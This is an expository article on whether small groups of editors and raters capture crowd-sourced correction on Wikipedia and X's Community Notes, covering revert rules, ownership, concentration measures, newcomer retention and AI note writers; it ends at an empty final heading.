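# Entrenched gatekeepers in crowd-sourced correction systems and AI fact-checking

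## How crowd-sourced correction works and what capture means

In a crowd-sourced correction system, volunteers propose corrections to published material, and other volunteers, helped by rules or an algorithm, decide which corrections stand. The best-known examples are Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia founded in 2001, and Community Notes, which places short, sourced comments under misleading posts on the social network X. Community Notes began as Birdwatch in January 2021, when X was still Twitter. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems, and Meta has ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X.

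*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data now run to June 2026, counts about 1.4 million people who have written or rated at least one note. In a typical month, some 40,000 people write a note and about 605,000 write or rate one. Wikipedia has more than 250,000 active editors a month. Yet in both systems a small share of the participants does most of the work. Many of these people are just industrious, but some may be gatekeepers, meaning contributors, groups or operators whose approval or inaction in practice decides whether readers see a correction. The two are hard to tell apart because a conscientious editor who undoes bad changes and a possessive one who undoes all changes can have very similar edit histories.

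### A correction on Wikipedia

Suppose a reader notices that a Wikipedia article gives the wrong year for a factory's closure, corrects it, and cites a newspaper. On most pages, the change goes live immediately without anyone's approval. Any other editor can then undo the change, which is called reverting it. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, undoing part of a change or retyping the old text by hand also counts as a revert. An editor who reverts should give reasons in the short summary attached to the edit or on the article's discussion page, called the talk page.

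If the reader puts the new year back and someone removes it again, an edit war has begun. Under the three-revert rule, no editor may make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Administrators usually block first-time violators for a day. They can also block editors for edit warring below that limit, and being right about the facts does not excuse it. Reverts of obvious vandalism, clear copyright violations and poorly sourced claims that could harm living people are exempt.

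The rule counts reverts per person, which favours whichever side has more people. If two editors take turns removing the new year, the reader will have used all three permitted reverts when each editor has used only two, and the old year stays. This can happen even if the editors didn't plan it. Under the policy, a second editor's unprompted revert even counts as a sign of consensus, which is sensible when that editor came to the article independently but much less so when the two always back each other up.

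The argument then moves to the talk page. Wikipedia settles content by consensus, and the quality of the arguments is supposed to matter more than the number of people on each side. If the editors can't agree there, the reader can ask for a third opinion or go to a noticeboard where moderators help the parties compromise. The reader can also open a request for comment, a neutrally worded notice that invites editors from elsewhere on the site. These procedures are an outsider's best chance of being heard by people other than the article's regulars. But they take time and some knowledge of how Wikipedia works, and a person who came to fix one date may have neither.

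A persistent dispute may reach an administrator, a volunteer with the technical power to block accounts, delete pages and restrict who can edit an article. The English Wikipedia had 861 administrators in April 2024. Each had gone through a week of public discussion, in which more than 75% support is usually enough for appointment. Under Wikipedia's administrators policy, they must not use these powers to gain an advantage in their own disputes. An administrator would not ordinarily rule on when the factory closed, but blocking one of the parties, or protecting the page while it shows the old year, can have nearly the same effect while the block or protection lasts. Anyone who thinks a block is improper can appeal and can ask the wider community to review the administrator's actions. The Arbitration Committee, a panel above the administrators, can take their powers away. When someone complains,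 others are likely to examine the complainant's conduct too.

### A correction on Community Notes

On X, by contrast, a note that a contributor proposes stays hidden from the public unless enough people act.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) explains that contributors need an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. At first they can only rate other people's notes. Their rating score starts at zero, rises when a rating matches the status the note eventually receives, and falls when it does not. At a score of five they can write notes. Contributors whose notes repeatedly end up as Not Helpful can temporarily lose the ability to write, as Twitter announced in 2022. These rules filter out careless and hostile raters, but they also require newcomers to earn the right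 to write by agreeing with other raters' verdicts. Someone who keeps dissenting therefore waits longer, whether or not the dissent is justified.

A contributor who has earned the right can propose a note on any post. Ordinary users can also request one, and if enough do, the system alerts the writers with the best records. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A bridging algorithm converts these ratings into a status, rewarding approval from people who usually disagree rather than the number of approvals. Notes with Helpful status appear under the post for everyone. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be marked Helpful and about five to be marked Not Helpful, according to Miller and colleagues. Notes with neither status stay at "Needs More Ratings", where only contributors can see them. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 87.7% of all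 notes in the system's first four years stayed at this status. Only 8.3% became Helpful, after an average wait of 26 hours.

A note can lose Helpful status after reaching it. The Columbia Journalism Review followed one note on a post by an account named Shadow of Ezra. A contributor proposed the note on the day of the post, and it became Helpful about three hours later. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of a Telegram channel to vote it down. About a day later, the note had returned to "Needs More Ratings" and was no longer publicly visible. The timing is consistent with a successful campaign but does not prove one, because ordinary ratings also change scores. A note's status locks after two weeks without a change, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026).

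A post's author has little formal power over a note. X lets authors request additional review, and anyone can report a note that breaks the platform's rules, but the company says its own teams cannot edit notes. On Meta's *Community Notes*, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, authors receive a notification but cannot remove the note. Raters can stop a note by marking it down or never rating it. The platform also has control, though less visibly, because it decides who may join and how the algorithm scores ratings. X has changed its decision rules several times.

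A gatekeeper therefore blocks corrections differently in the two systems. On Wikipedia, the gatekeeper has to undo a correction, repeatedly if necessary, in an edit history that anyone can read. On Community Notes, a lack of agreement among raters is often enough to keep a correction out. X publishes the ratings without the raters' names, and nobody has to explain why they did not rate a note.

### Measuring concentration

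Concentration means that a small share of contributors does a large share of the work. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone contributes equally, towards 1, when one person contributes everything. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, use the standard formula:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2 × n × total contributions)

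Here xᵢ is the number of contributions by person i, and n is the number of people. Five contributors might make 1, 1, 1, 2 and 15 edits, 20 in all. The numerator adds up the differences between pairs of people. The three people with one edit do not differ from each other. Each differs by 1 from the person with two edits, which adds 3, and by 14 from the person with fifteen, which adds 42. The remaining pair differs by 13, bringing the total to 58. The formula counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 116. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 20 = 200, so G is 0.58. G would be 0 if all five people had made four edits each, and 0.8, the highest value possible with five people, if one person had made all twenty. This maximum gets close to 1 only in large groups.

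The same inequality can be drawn as a Lorenz curve, which plots the cumulative share of edits against the cumulative share of contributors, ordered from least to most active. In the example, the first four people, 80% of the group, made 25% of the edits, and the last person made the other 75%. The further the curve falls below the diagonal of perfect equality, the higher the Gini coefficient.

The coefficient depends heavily on who is counted. Adding five members who signed up but never edited raises it from 0.58 to 0.79 in the example, although nobody's behavior has changed. Two published figures are comparable only if both include inactive members or both exclude them. Nudo and colleagues, who report 0.78 for Community Notes ratings between 2021 and 2025, count only people who rated at least one note.

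More importantly, the coefficient doesn't measure what the edits do. G is 0.58 whether the person with fifteen edits corrected fifteen spelling mistakes that others had left or reverted the other four contributors every time they edited the page.

### Telling capture from hard work

A system is captured when a small group controls outcomes, outsiders with good evidence cannot overturn the group's decisions, and the results are worse or more biased by some outside standard. Capture is a stronger claim than concentration, and its three conditions can be tested separately.

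A first test for capture is whether the outcome would change if the group were absent. Community Notes is unusually well suited to this test because X publishes both the ratings and the scoring code. Nudo and colleagues deleted selected raters from the data, reran the algorithm and compared the notes that came out as Helpful. Leaving out even a small fraction of the most active raters changed the set substantially. But such a rerun holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, and if the busiest raters had really been away, others might have rated more, or rated different notes. Wikipedia has no scoring code to rerun, so evidence there has to come from comparisons, for instance between an article before and after its most active editor leaves. On either system, a positive result is ambiguous, because removing the people who do most of any job will usually change the results, however fairly they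 were doing it.

One test for capture is whether outsiders with good evidence can overturn the group's decisions. Wikipedia's ownership of content policy makes nearly the same distinction. It treats editors who built up an article and revert changes they think harmful as stewards, provided they justify the reverts by citing policy, earlier discussions or specific faults in the new text. Being the main or only author of a page is also allowed. Ownership begins when an editor disregards other people's contributions, and a strong sign of it is repeatedly reverting changes without giving a reason after someone has asked for one. An outsider's defeat proves little by itself, because outsiders are often wrong, so someone has to judge the evidence independently of the people who rejected it. A formal appeal route doesn't show that outsiders can overturn decisions if hardly anyone who needs it has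 the time or knowledge to use it.

On Community Notes, an outsider cannot make a case to a neutral third party in this way. A contributor with better evidence can put it in a rival note, but that note needs ratings from the same pool of raters.

The remaining test is the quality of the results, judged by a standard the group does not control. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite one such check, in which medical professionals examined 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. This is good evidence that the crowd produces accurate notes, at least on a topic with a body of recognised experts. But it does not measure the damage done by a group that blocks good notes, because those notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, included unseen notes in its study of the 2024 US presidential election and reported that X never showed users 74% of the accurate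 notes, a figure that Mohammadi and colleagues repeat. That is a poor result, but it does not identify the cause, since too few raters or honest disagreement between large political camps would produce the same number as a determined clique.

A claim of capture needs evidence for all three points, but most studies provide it for only one or two. Evidence about possessive Wikipedia editors, organised rating campaigns or automated note writers may therefore not be enough to establish capture.

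### Three meanings of AI fact-checking

The phrase "AI fact-checking" covers three activities, and the person or company able to block a correction differs between them.

One use of AI in crowd-sourced correction is to write corrections of what people post. Since September 2025, X has let automated accounts, known as AI note writers, submit notes to Community Notes, where human contributors rate them like any others. These volunteers still decide which notes the public sees, but AI note writers now strongly influence which notes they can choose from.

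Users can also ask a chatbot whether something is true. On X, people do this by replying to a post with "@grok is this true?", which prompts an answer from Grok, the platform's own AI model. No volunteer rates the answer before it appears. If it is wrong, the user can argue with it or ask again, but the company that trains and runs the model controls how it answers. Miller and colleagues report that X treats such questions as a signal that a post may need a note, and uses them to select the posts it offers to AI note writers.

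The third reverses this, with people correcting what an AI system has written. X introduced a form of it in February 2026 with collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues describe how the system evaluates suggestions and holds back revisions it classes as minor or redundant. Contributors' ratings still determine whether the note is shown, but a person who spots an error in the draft can correct it only if the model accepts the change.

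## How Wikipedia editors defend articles: ownership and edit wars

Most people who edit Wikipedia do so only a few times. *Teams without teams* (2026), which covers 10.4 million edits, reports that about two-thirds of the nearly two million editors of the English Wikipedia's medical articles made only one edit, and fewer than 10% made more than five. *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026) reports that accounts with at least 1,000 edits, some of them automated, are about 0.08% of all editors but make 61% of all edits.

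An established article is therefore likely to have a few regular editors, who know its text, sources and old arguments, and many occasional ones. The regulars usually check the changes that occasional editors make. Edits need checking because some are vandalism. *Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text* (Flöck, 2016) cites an estimate of about 7%. Wikipedia was then receiving around three million edits a month, so this would mean about 210,000 acts of vandalism a month, not counting advertising and hoaxes.

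### Ownership and stewardship

Wikipedia's ownership of content policy gives nobody the right to act as the owner of an article or any part of it, not even the article's author or the person or company it describes. Regular editors may still act as stewards if they justify their reverts.

The policy lists signs that an editor is treating an article as their own. These include claiming a right to review changes before they go in and reverting a change as "unnecessary" without saying that it does any harm. When two wordings are equally good, such reverts mean that the regular editor's wording always stays. Other signs are typical remarks, such as asking newcomers whether they are qualified, pointing out how few edits they have made, or telling them to clear a change with a WikiProject, a group of volunteers who look after a subject area. No single remark is proof, and under the policy, editors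 should look for a pattern.

Ownership can also involve several people, most simply when others defend one dominant editor's version. According to the policy, this can frustrate experienced editors as well as new ones. Its advice is to discuss the text rather than the people, and to go to dispute resolution if that fails. Complaining about ownership directly is risky, because other editors may take the accusation as a personal attack.

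The line between protecting an article and claiming ownership of it is less clear in practice than in Wikipedia's policy. For featured articles, which have passed a community review of their quality, the policy suggests discussing significant changes on the talk page first. A regular editor who asks for this may be protecting careful work or demanding a right of approval. The reasons given for a revert help to distinguish the two, but an experienced editor can find a policy to cite for almost any revert, including a possessive one, so someone has to judge whether the reason fits the edit.

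### Editors who call themselves maintainers

Some editors announce that they maintain an article by putting a ready-made banner, the "maintained" template, on its talk page. Thom-Santelli, Cosley and Gay (2009), in *What's mine is mine*, found about 1,100 pages with this template and interviewed 15 of the editors who used it, ten men and five women, for about an hour each.

The interviews were about territoriality, the expression of ownership towards something in a shared space. The banner marks the territory by showing visitors that someone is in charge of the article and whom to ask. The maintainers also monitored their articles, which is easy with Wikipedia's watchlist because it shows every new change to the pages an editor follows. A maintainer who sees an unwelcome change defends the article by acting to keep control of the text. According to Thom-Santelli's dissertation, *Expressing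 Territoriality In Online Collaborative Environments*, the maintainers also used these features to pass on what they knew about editing the article to possible contributors.

The maintainers told interviewers that they asserted control for the sake of quality. Thom-Santelli and colleagues take this explanation seriously, arguing that territoriality can help Wikipedia keep people with expertise, though it may also put off newcomers. But people are not always good judges of their own motives. These 15 had also volunteered for a public role, so the sample would have missed possessive editors who never put up a banner.

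*I Don't Feel Like It Is 'Mine' at All*, a survey of 117 editors, found both an individual and a community sense of ownership. Feeling that an article is "ours" can make editors welcome help, but it can also unite the kind of group that the ownership policy warns about.

Defensiveness also occurs outside Wikipedia. Thom-Santelli's dissertation includes a field study of an art museum where visitors could label the works on a mobile system and vote on each other's labels. Experts felt more ownership of the museum and of their own labels than novices did, and they were more likely to vote down novices' labels.

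Flöck suggests that defensive reverts on Wikipedia may come from possessiveness about text an editor has written or from wariness learned by dealing with vandals. An editor who has to check hundreds of changes cannot study each one and may start to rely on quick signs, such as a new account, no account, or a missing edit summary. These signs flag many vandals, but also well-meaning people who don't know the customs. Flöck offers this as a hypothesis and sets out the data needed to test it.

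The two explanations predict different behavior. A wary editor should accept a change from a known colleague that they would revert from a stranger, while a possessive editor should object to it from either.

### What happens when an edit removes other people's words

*A Jury of Your Peers* (Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues, 2009), the best-known statistical study of ownership on Wikipedia, bears on this difference. The researchers examined what predicts whether someone will later revert an edit. They used a random sample of about 1.4 million edits by registered users from a January 2008 copy of the English Wikipedia, leaving out automated accounts. They reasoned that in an ideal review system, the quality of the work would matter, regardless of whose words an edit removed.

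Halfaker and colleagues first traced each word in an article to the editor who had added it. For every edit in the sample, they then counted the people whose words the edit removed, including only those who had edited the article or its talk page in the previous two weeks and so were most likely to notice. They called this measure "stepping on toes".

To separate ownership from quality, they needed a measure of quality that a computer could apply to any edit. They used persistence, the number of later revisions a word survives, on the assumption that each later editor has had a chance to remove it. They calculated the average persistence of the words each editor had added in their last 20 edits, and the persistence of the words the new edit removed. Other variables recorded the editor's experience, how many of those 20 edits other people had reverted, and the number of words added and removed.

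A logistic regression then estimated how each variable changes the odds of a revert while the others stay the same. The odds are the chance of a revert divided by the chance of no revert. The results are changes in the logarithm of the odds, which the last column below converts into percentages.

| One standard deviation more of this variable | Change in log-odds | Change in odds of a revert |
|---|---|---|
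| Share of the editor's recent edits reverted for reasons other than vandalism | +0.318 | +37% |
| Active editors whose words the edit removes (logarithm) | +0.231 | +26% |
| Share of the editor's recent edits reverted as vandalism | +0.217 | +24% |
| Persistence of the removed words (logarithm) | +0.164 | +18% |
| Persistence of the editor's own recent words (logarithm) | −0.183 | −17% |
| Editing sessions completed | −0.252 | −22% |

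A 26% increase in the odds of a revert is a small change in absolute terms, because most edits survive. If the model's constant represents an average edit, one standard deviation more on the ownership measure raises the chance of a revert from about 2.9% to about 3.6%. But in the raw data, without controls, the chance rises to about one in two for edits that remove the words of the most active editors.

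Experience did not protect editors from this. When Halfaker and colleagues looked only at editors who had started at least 90 days earlier, most other variables became weaker predictors, but the ownership coefficient rose slightly, to 0.249. Ownership was the only variable that lost no strength in any subset they tried. Wariness of strangers does not easily explain this result, because it should fade once an editor has a history on the site. Citing policy often did not seem to help either.

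Halfaker and colleagues conclude that editors "appear to inappropriately defend their own contributions". Their regression is stronger evidence that editors defend their contributions than that they do so inappropriately. It measures whether anyone reverted an edit, but not whether that person had written the removed text. When an edit removes text by five active editors, at least five people are likely to look at it, and more reviewers will find more faults even if none of them is possessive.

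The model also does not directly measure whether the edit was an improvement. It includes the editor's record and how long the removed words had lasted, but a good editor can make a bad change. It does not control for how controversial the article is either, and controversial articles tend to have many active editors and many reverts, which would produce some of the same association. A stronger test would have independent judges rate the edits without knowing whose words had been removed, then check whether the editors who wrote those words had reverted good changes more often than other editors did.

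### How an edit war runs

Wikipedia's recommended way of handling a disputed change is called "bold, revert, discuss". An editor makes the change, someone who disagrees reverts it, and the two then discuss it. If they keep reverting each other instead of talking, the dispute becomes an edit war.

The three-revert rule is meant to stop edit wars quickly by limiting each person to three reverts a day. Between two people, it slightly favours the one who adds something. Suppose a newcomer adds a paragraph, a regular removes it, and the newcomer restores it. If both continue to the limit, the regular runs out first, having made the first revert, and the newcomer's third restoration leaves the paragraph in place.

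Adding a second regular reverses the result, as in the dispute over the factory's closing date. The two allies can make six reverts between them and the newcomer only three, so their fourth removal stands for the day, and they still have two reverts left. Each additional ally adds three more, but four reverts are always enough against one person.

A newcomer who rewrites an existing sentence is worse off than one who adds a new sentence. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, the first rewrite can count as a revert. If it does, the newcomer has only two reverts left, and a single regular editor can outlast the newcomer.

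On some contentious topics, administrators or the Arbitration Committee impose a stricter limit of one revert per editor. This shortens edit wars, but the side with more editors still has an advantage. When two allies oppose a newcomer, one deletes the newcomer's paragraph, the newcomer restores it, and the other ally deletes it again.

The policy has safeguards besides the power to block people who stay under the limit. A fourth revert just after the 24 hours are up usually counts as edit warring. Reverts by one person from several accounts count together, and when several people are fighting, administrators should consider all sides. But these safeguards work best against one stubborn person or a person with false accounts. Two people who watch the same article and share a view may never need to break a rule. Wikipedia also doesn't detect violations automatically, so someone has to report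 them, and regulars are more likely to know where to do that.

This advantage is often useful because it lets two reasonable editors outlast one crank without spending the whole day on it. But the rule applies regardless of which side has the better source, so editors have to settle that question on the talk page.

Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, read talk-page discussions of disputed articles and found that a few very active editors dominated them, arguing back and forth and hardly ever changing their minds. People who joined later had little chance of becoming main participants. Debates rarely ended on their merits, and more often ended because outsiders stepped in, the participants became exhausted, or one side clearly outnumbered the other. Yasseri and colleagues acknowledge that these were impressions from reading, but they used them to form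 a hypothesis they could test with numbers, that a few people do most of the fighting.

### Measuring edit wars

Counting reverts is a poor way to find edit wars, because popular articles attract vandals, whose edits are also reverted. In an early sample, the peaceful article on Benjamin Franklin had more reverts than the contested one on euthanasia. *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues, 2011) therefore counts only mutual reverts, in which each of two editors has reverted the other at least once, since vandals usually don't stay long enough to revert back.

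Their measure of controversy, M, is

M = E × (sum of min(Nᵈ, Nʳ) over all mutually reverting pairs except the top pair)

Here Nᵈ and Nʳ are the numbers of edits that the two editors in a pair have made to the article. The formula uses the smaller number, so a pair scores highly only if both have edited the article many times. E is the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts. The formula leaves out the highest-scoring pair so that a quarrel between two people doesn't make an article look controversial.

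For example, suppose A has made 200 edits to an article, B 120, C 50 and D 3. A has exchanged reverts with each of the others, who have not reverted one another. The pair A and B scores 120, A and C scores 50, and A and D scores 3. Without the highest-scoring pair, the sum is 53. Four people took part, so M is 4 × 53 = 212.

Later descriptions of the formula differ in how they define E. *A practical approach to language complexity* (2012) and *Contested Citations* (2025), a study of disputes over scientific sources, both define it as the number of all editors of the article. If 60 people had edited the article in the example, M would be 60 × 53 = 3,180. The difference matters because researchers often treat an article as controversial when M is above 1,000. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which definition each one used.

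Sumi and colleagues tested the measure by reading random samples of 30 articles at different levels of M. They judged 27% of the articles controversial at M = 50, 60% at M = 1,000 and 97% at M = 31,000. Of the 30 articles ranked highest by M in each of five language editions, an average of 95% were controversial, against 61% for a simple count of edits. Counting the warning tags that editors put on disputed articles did slightly better than M in English but worked less well in some smaller editions. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) adds that an independent study found M to be among the most reliable ways to identify very controversial articles.

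By this measure, serious conflict was rare. Sumi and colleagues estimated that about 24,000 of the English Wikipedia's three million articles, less than 1%, were controversial. Yasseri and colleagues found about 12,000 articles with M above 1,000 and fewer than 100 above a million. Both studies used copies of Wikipedia from 2009 or 2010, so the numbers will have changed.

Most of the conflict was between a few editors. For many articles, and for long periods of their history, the five pairs of editors who reverted each other most accounted for more than half of M. Their share fell below half only on articles that were already controversial and had more than 10,000 edits.

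Those exceptions were the worst wars. Yasseri and colleagues found that new editors kept joining them and replacing earlier ones, so the cause was not a small group that refused to move. Other controversial articles settled down after one period of intense conflict, or went through several cycles of war and peace. In a sample of 44 articles on solid facts and concepts, about 1,300 edits passed between one war and the next. The researchers suggest that newcomers who were unhappy with the settled text may have started some of the new wars. Regular editors of such a page could easily see turning newcomers away as a way to keep the peace.

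M is much less useful for finding ownership. If a regular reverts 50 newcomers in a year and none of them tries again, M is zero because none of the reverts is mutual. If one newcomer fights back, M is still zero because the formula leaves out the top pair. Even when other pairs are fighting, a newcomer with two edits adds at most two points to the sum for each opponent. These choices make sense for filtering out vandalism, but they make an article whose owner always wins at once look as peaceful as one that everybody agrees on. We therefore can't infer how many articles have possessive regulars from the finding that fewer than 1% are controversial.

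### Quality or control

The best argument for the regulars is that their work lasts. Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen (2009), in *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made*, found that the contributions of power editors, the small group who do most of the editing, survive longer than other people's. The obvious explanation is that power editors write better text. They may know the sources and the house style, and avoid changes that are bound to fail. If so, readers benefit from having a small group do most of the work, and newcomers' edits disappear more often because more of them are bad.

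Text can also last because someone defends it, which is hard to detect from a persistence score. In the measure that Halfaker and colleagues used, words that are deleted and then restored by a revert go on accumulating revisions. This works well for its intended purpose, which is to stop vandals from ruining the record of good text. But if five people delete a sentence over the course of a year and its author puts it back each time, the sentence may finish the year with the same high score as one that nobody ever objected to.

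Some evidence suggests that persistence also reflects quality. Halfaker and colleagues compared it with the grades that Wikipedia volunteers give to articles. Over six months, an article's grade rose by about a tenth of a step more if its active editors' average persistence was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for other factors. The effect is small, though most articles' grades did not change at all in that time. The graders usually belong to WikiProjects in the same subject area and may share the regulars' views, so their grades are only partly an independent standard.

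The same study cites earlier research in which editors repaired 42% of vandalism before a second reader was likely to see it, and 70% within ten views. Watchful regulars deserve much of the credit. But these figures cover obvious damage, and don't show what happens when a newcomer makes a reasonable change to a sentence that a regular wrote.

To better separate quality from control, researchers could track text after its author leaves Wikipedia. Good text should survive, while text that lasted only because someone guarded it should start to disappear, at least on pages with enough active editors to notice its faults. Researchers would also need to check whether another regular editor had taken over the guarding.

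### Recent evidence from contested articles

*Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) examined edits made from 2001 to 2024 to about 450,000 titles in more than 150 language editions of Wikipedia. On science and cooking, the busiest editors faced fewer reverts. But on conspiracy theories and subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, people who edited more were more likely to have their edits reverted, which would be unlikely if heavy editors generally controlled contested articles.

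This is evidence against the idea that a long record protects an editor from being reverted. It may mean that each side of a dispute has its own heavy editors, who revert each other. The pattern is also partly automatic, because every revert counts as an edit, so people who fight a lot become heavy editors. Some editors could still control individual articles, and an average over thousands of pages would hide this.

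*Framing War Across Languages* (2026) comes closer to testing whether concentrated editing affects what readers see. It compares how Wikipedia articles about wars portray the opposing sides, including how far the text presents each side as acting by its own choice (its agency). In articles where fewer people did more of the editing, the enemy had less agency and the gap in agency between the two sides was larger. Articles with more editors tended to describe both sides as more powerful and the enemy more positively.

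This finding is more relevant to capture than another Gini coefficient would be, because the regulars do not control whether framing counts as one-sided. It is still only a correlation. An article may have few editors because its language edition is small, and those few may all come from one side of the war. The bias would then come from who speaks the language, even if nobody had been driven away. To show capture, researchers would also have to find editors who brought good sources for the other side and lost the dispute.

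*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, warns against judging editors from isolated reverts. Understanding a revert requires reading the dispute around it. An editor may remove a passage because its author was banned from the topic, the material was moving to a separate article, or the sources needed improving first. The passage may return a few edits later. How long a bad change stays up also matters, since almost nobody sees one that lasts a few seconds.

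An outsider who loses to an article's regulars can still appeal to the wider community, unless a small group controls the whole language edition. On the English Wikipedia, fewer people now do the work these appeals depend on. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 25 years of edits, excluding those by bots and unregistered users. The monthly Gini coefficient for article edits has stayed at about 0.8 since 2005, but the share of edits made by the top 1% of active editors has grown, both in articles and on their talk pages.

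The decline is greater in governance. In June 2025, 3.5% of active editors worked on project pages, which include policies and requests for comment, down from a peak of 9.7%. Only 0.8% took part in the attached talk pages, down from a peak of 7%. This leaves fewer independent people to hear a complaint, though it does not mean that insiders have shut others out, since anyone may join these discussions. Reeves and colleagues warn of delays in decisions and oversight as the experienced group shrinks. They also cite a study by Im and colleagues of 7,316 requests for comment, which found that many were less effective than they could have been because editors lacked the confidence to close the discussion and act on the result. When no one does so, the disputed text usually stays as the regulars left it.

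## Why newcomers leave Wikipedia and what keeps them

Wikipedia's pool of experienced editors shrinks when members leave and too few newcomers replace them. All volunteers eventually stop, so the number of newcomers who stay determines whether a broad or a narrow group reviews everyone else's corrections.

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia, meaning registered users who made at least five edits in a month, grew from hundreds in 2001 to thousands in 2004 and peaked at 56,400 in March 2007. It then began to fall, and newcomers were staying for less time. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) cites figures from Wikipedia's own Editor Trends Study showing that nearly 40% of those who joined before 2005 were still active a year later, compared with only 12–15% of those who joined after 2007.

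The best-known explanation is that of Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012). *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* argues that Wikipedia's response to its own growth caused at least part of the decline in active editors. As huge numbers of people arrived between 2004 and 2007, volunteers raised their standards, built software to remove bad edits quickly, and wrote down more rules. These measures protected the articles, but they also caused more work by well-meaning beginners to be rejected. Many of those beginners left, and those who stayed found the rules hard to change.

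### Automated first contact

The software consists of bots, which edit on their own, and tools that let people review edits very quickly. The first anti-vandalism bot appeared in 2006, after a group of people added references to the cartoon character Squidward across the encyclopedia. By 2012 a bot called ClueBot NG was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Huggle, one of the review tools, puts suspicious edits in a queue and lets the user approve or reject each one with a click. Twinkle adds similar shortcuts to the ordinary website. Both can also send a ready-made warning to the person who made the edit.

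*Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues, 2012) classified the first messages that 6.8 million users had received and found that bots and tools had come to send at least 80% of them. In 2008, 211 people, 0.019% of all editors, sent more than half of the first messages to new editors. First contact was thus extremely concentrated at the point where newcomers are most likely to give up, though this happened because a few people volunteered to check the edits of millions.

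Wikipedia's custom of "bold, revert, discuss" works only if the person who reverts an edit is willing to discuss it. *The Rise and Decline* measured how often newcomers got a reply when they wrote on the talk page after being reverted. Established editors who had reverted by hand replied within a week 67% of the time in 2005 and 56% in 2010. Twinkle users replied 53% of the time, but Huggle users only 7%. Bots never replied, though 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after an automated revert. Huggle's low figure may partly reflect its use against vandals, whom editors have no duty to answer. But the newcomers in this comparison were probably less likely to be vandals, because they had all written on the talk page and the study excluded posts that someone quickly removed.

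### Did good newcomers leave because of rejection?

More rejection would be justified if newcomers had become worse. To check this, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues drew 100 newcomers at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers read each person's first editing session, without seeing its date, and put the person in one of four categories: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who meant well but were not productive, and people whose edits were valuable. The five readers often disagreed about the exact category, but 93.6% of their ratings matched the group's on whether a newcomer belonged in the two good categories or the two bad ones. The analysis therefore counts everyone in the two good categories as a "desirable newcomer".

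The share of newcomers who were desirable fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had at least one edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who survived, meaning that they edited again between two and six months later, fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Each half-year sample had only about 80 desirable newcomers, so the number with a reverted edit rose from roughly five to fourteen, and the exact percentages are uncertain. Survival stayed low in every later sample, which is stronger evidence that something had changed.

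A logistic regression then estimated how newcomers' first experiences were related to their survival. It was run on 100,000 newcomers of all kinds and again on the 1,708 desirable ones. The table gives the coefficients for the yes-or-no variables as changes in the odds of survival.

| What happened to the newcomer | Change in odds of survival, all newcomers | Change in odds of survival, desirable newcomers |
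|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted an article they had worked on | −77% | −55% |
| Someone reverted an edit | −49% | −39% |
| Additional change if the revert came through a bot or tool | −49% | −88% |
| Another editor sent them a message within two months | +72% | +97% |

The 88% reduction is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 3% to about 99%. The figure for messages is also hard to interpret, because people who keep editing have more time to receive them. Among desirable newcomers, the unproductive ones probably received more reverts than the valuable ones and may have been more likely to leave even without them.

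Even if the estimates are right, first-session reverts explain little of the fall in survival. If a revert lowers the odds of survival by 39%, raising the share of newcomers reverted from 6.1% to 18.2% would reduce overall survival from 25.6% to about 24.6%. Even if every reverted newcomer had left, survival would have dropped only to about 22%, far above the actual 11.7%. Deleted articles, later reverts and other changes must account for the rest. In the regression, later newcomers were less likely to survive even after allowing for rejection.

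### Rules that became harder to change

The third part of the argument is about who writes the rules. In 2005, when Wikipedia introduced a formal process for new policies and guidelines, the community accepted 27 of 217 proposals. In 2006 it accepted 24 of 348. The acceptance rate then stayed at about 7.5%, and the number of proposals fell to 16 in 2011.

Changing an existing rule also became harder. In a regression on about 120,000 edits to rule pages, the odds of a revert rose over time and were higher for newer editors. *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) estimates that the odds were about 1.3 times as high for someone registered for a week as for someone registered for a year. Newer editors had more success with essays, which are advice pages that nobody has to follow, and the increase in rejection over time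 almost disappeared on those pages.

This evidence is consistent with an established group keeping control of the rules, but also with the project having finished its main rules. Rules that every newcomer could rewrite would not be much use. The study did not test whether newcomers left because they could not change the rules, and most people who make only a few edits have probably never tried to change them.

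### Why reverts can drive people away and still improve Wikipedia

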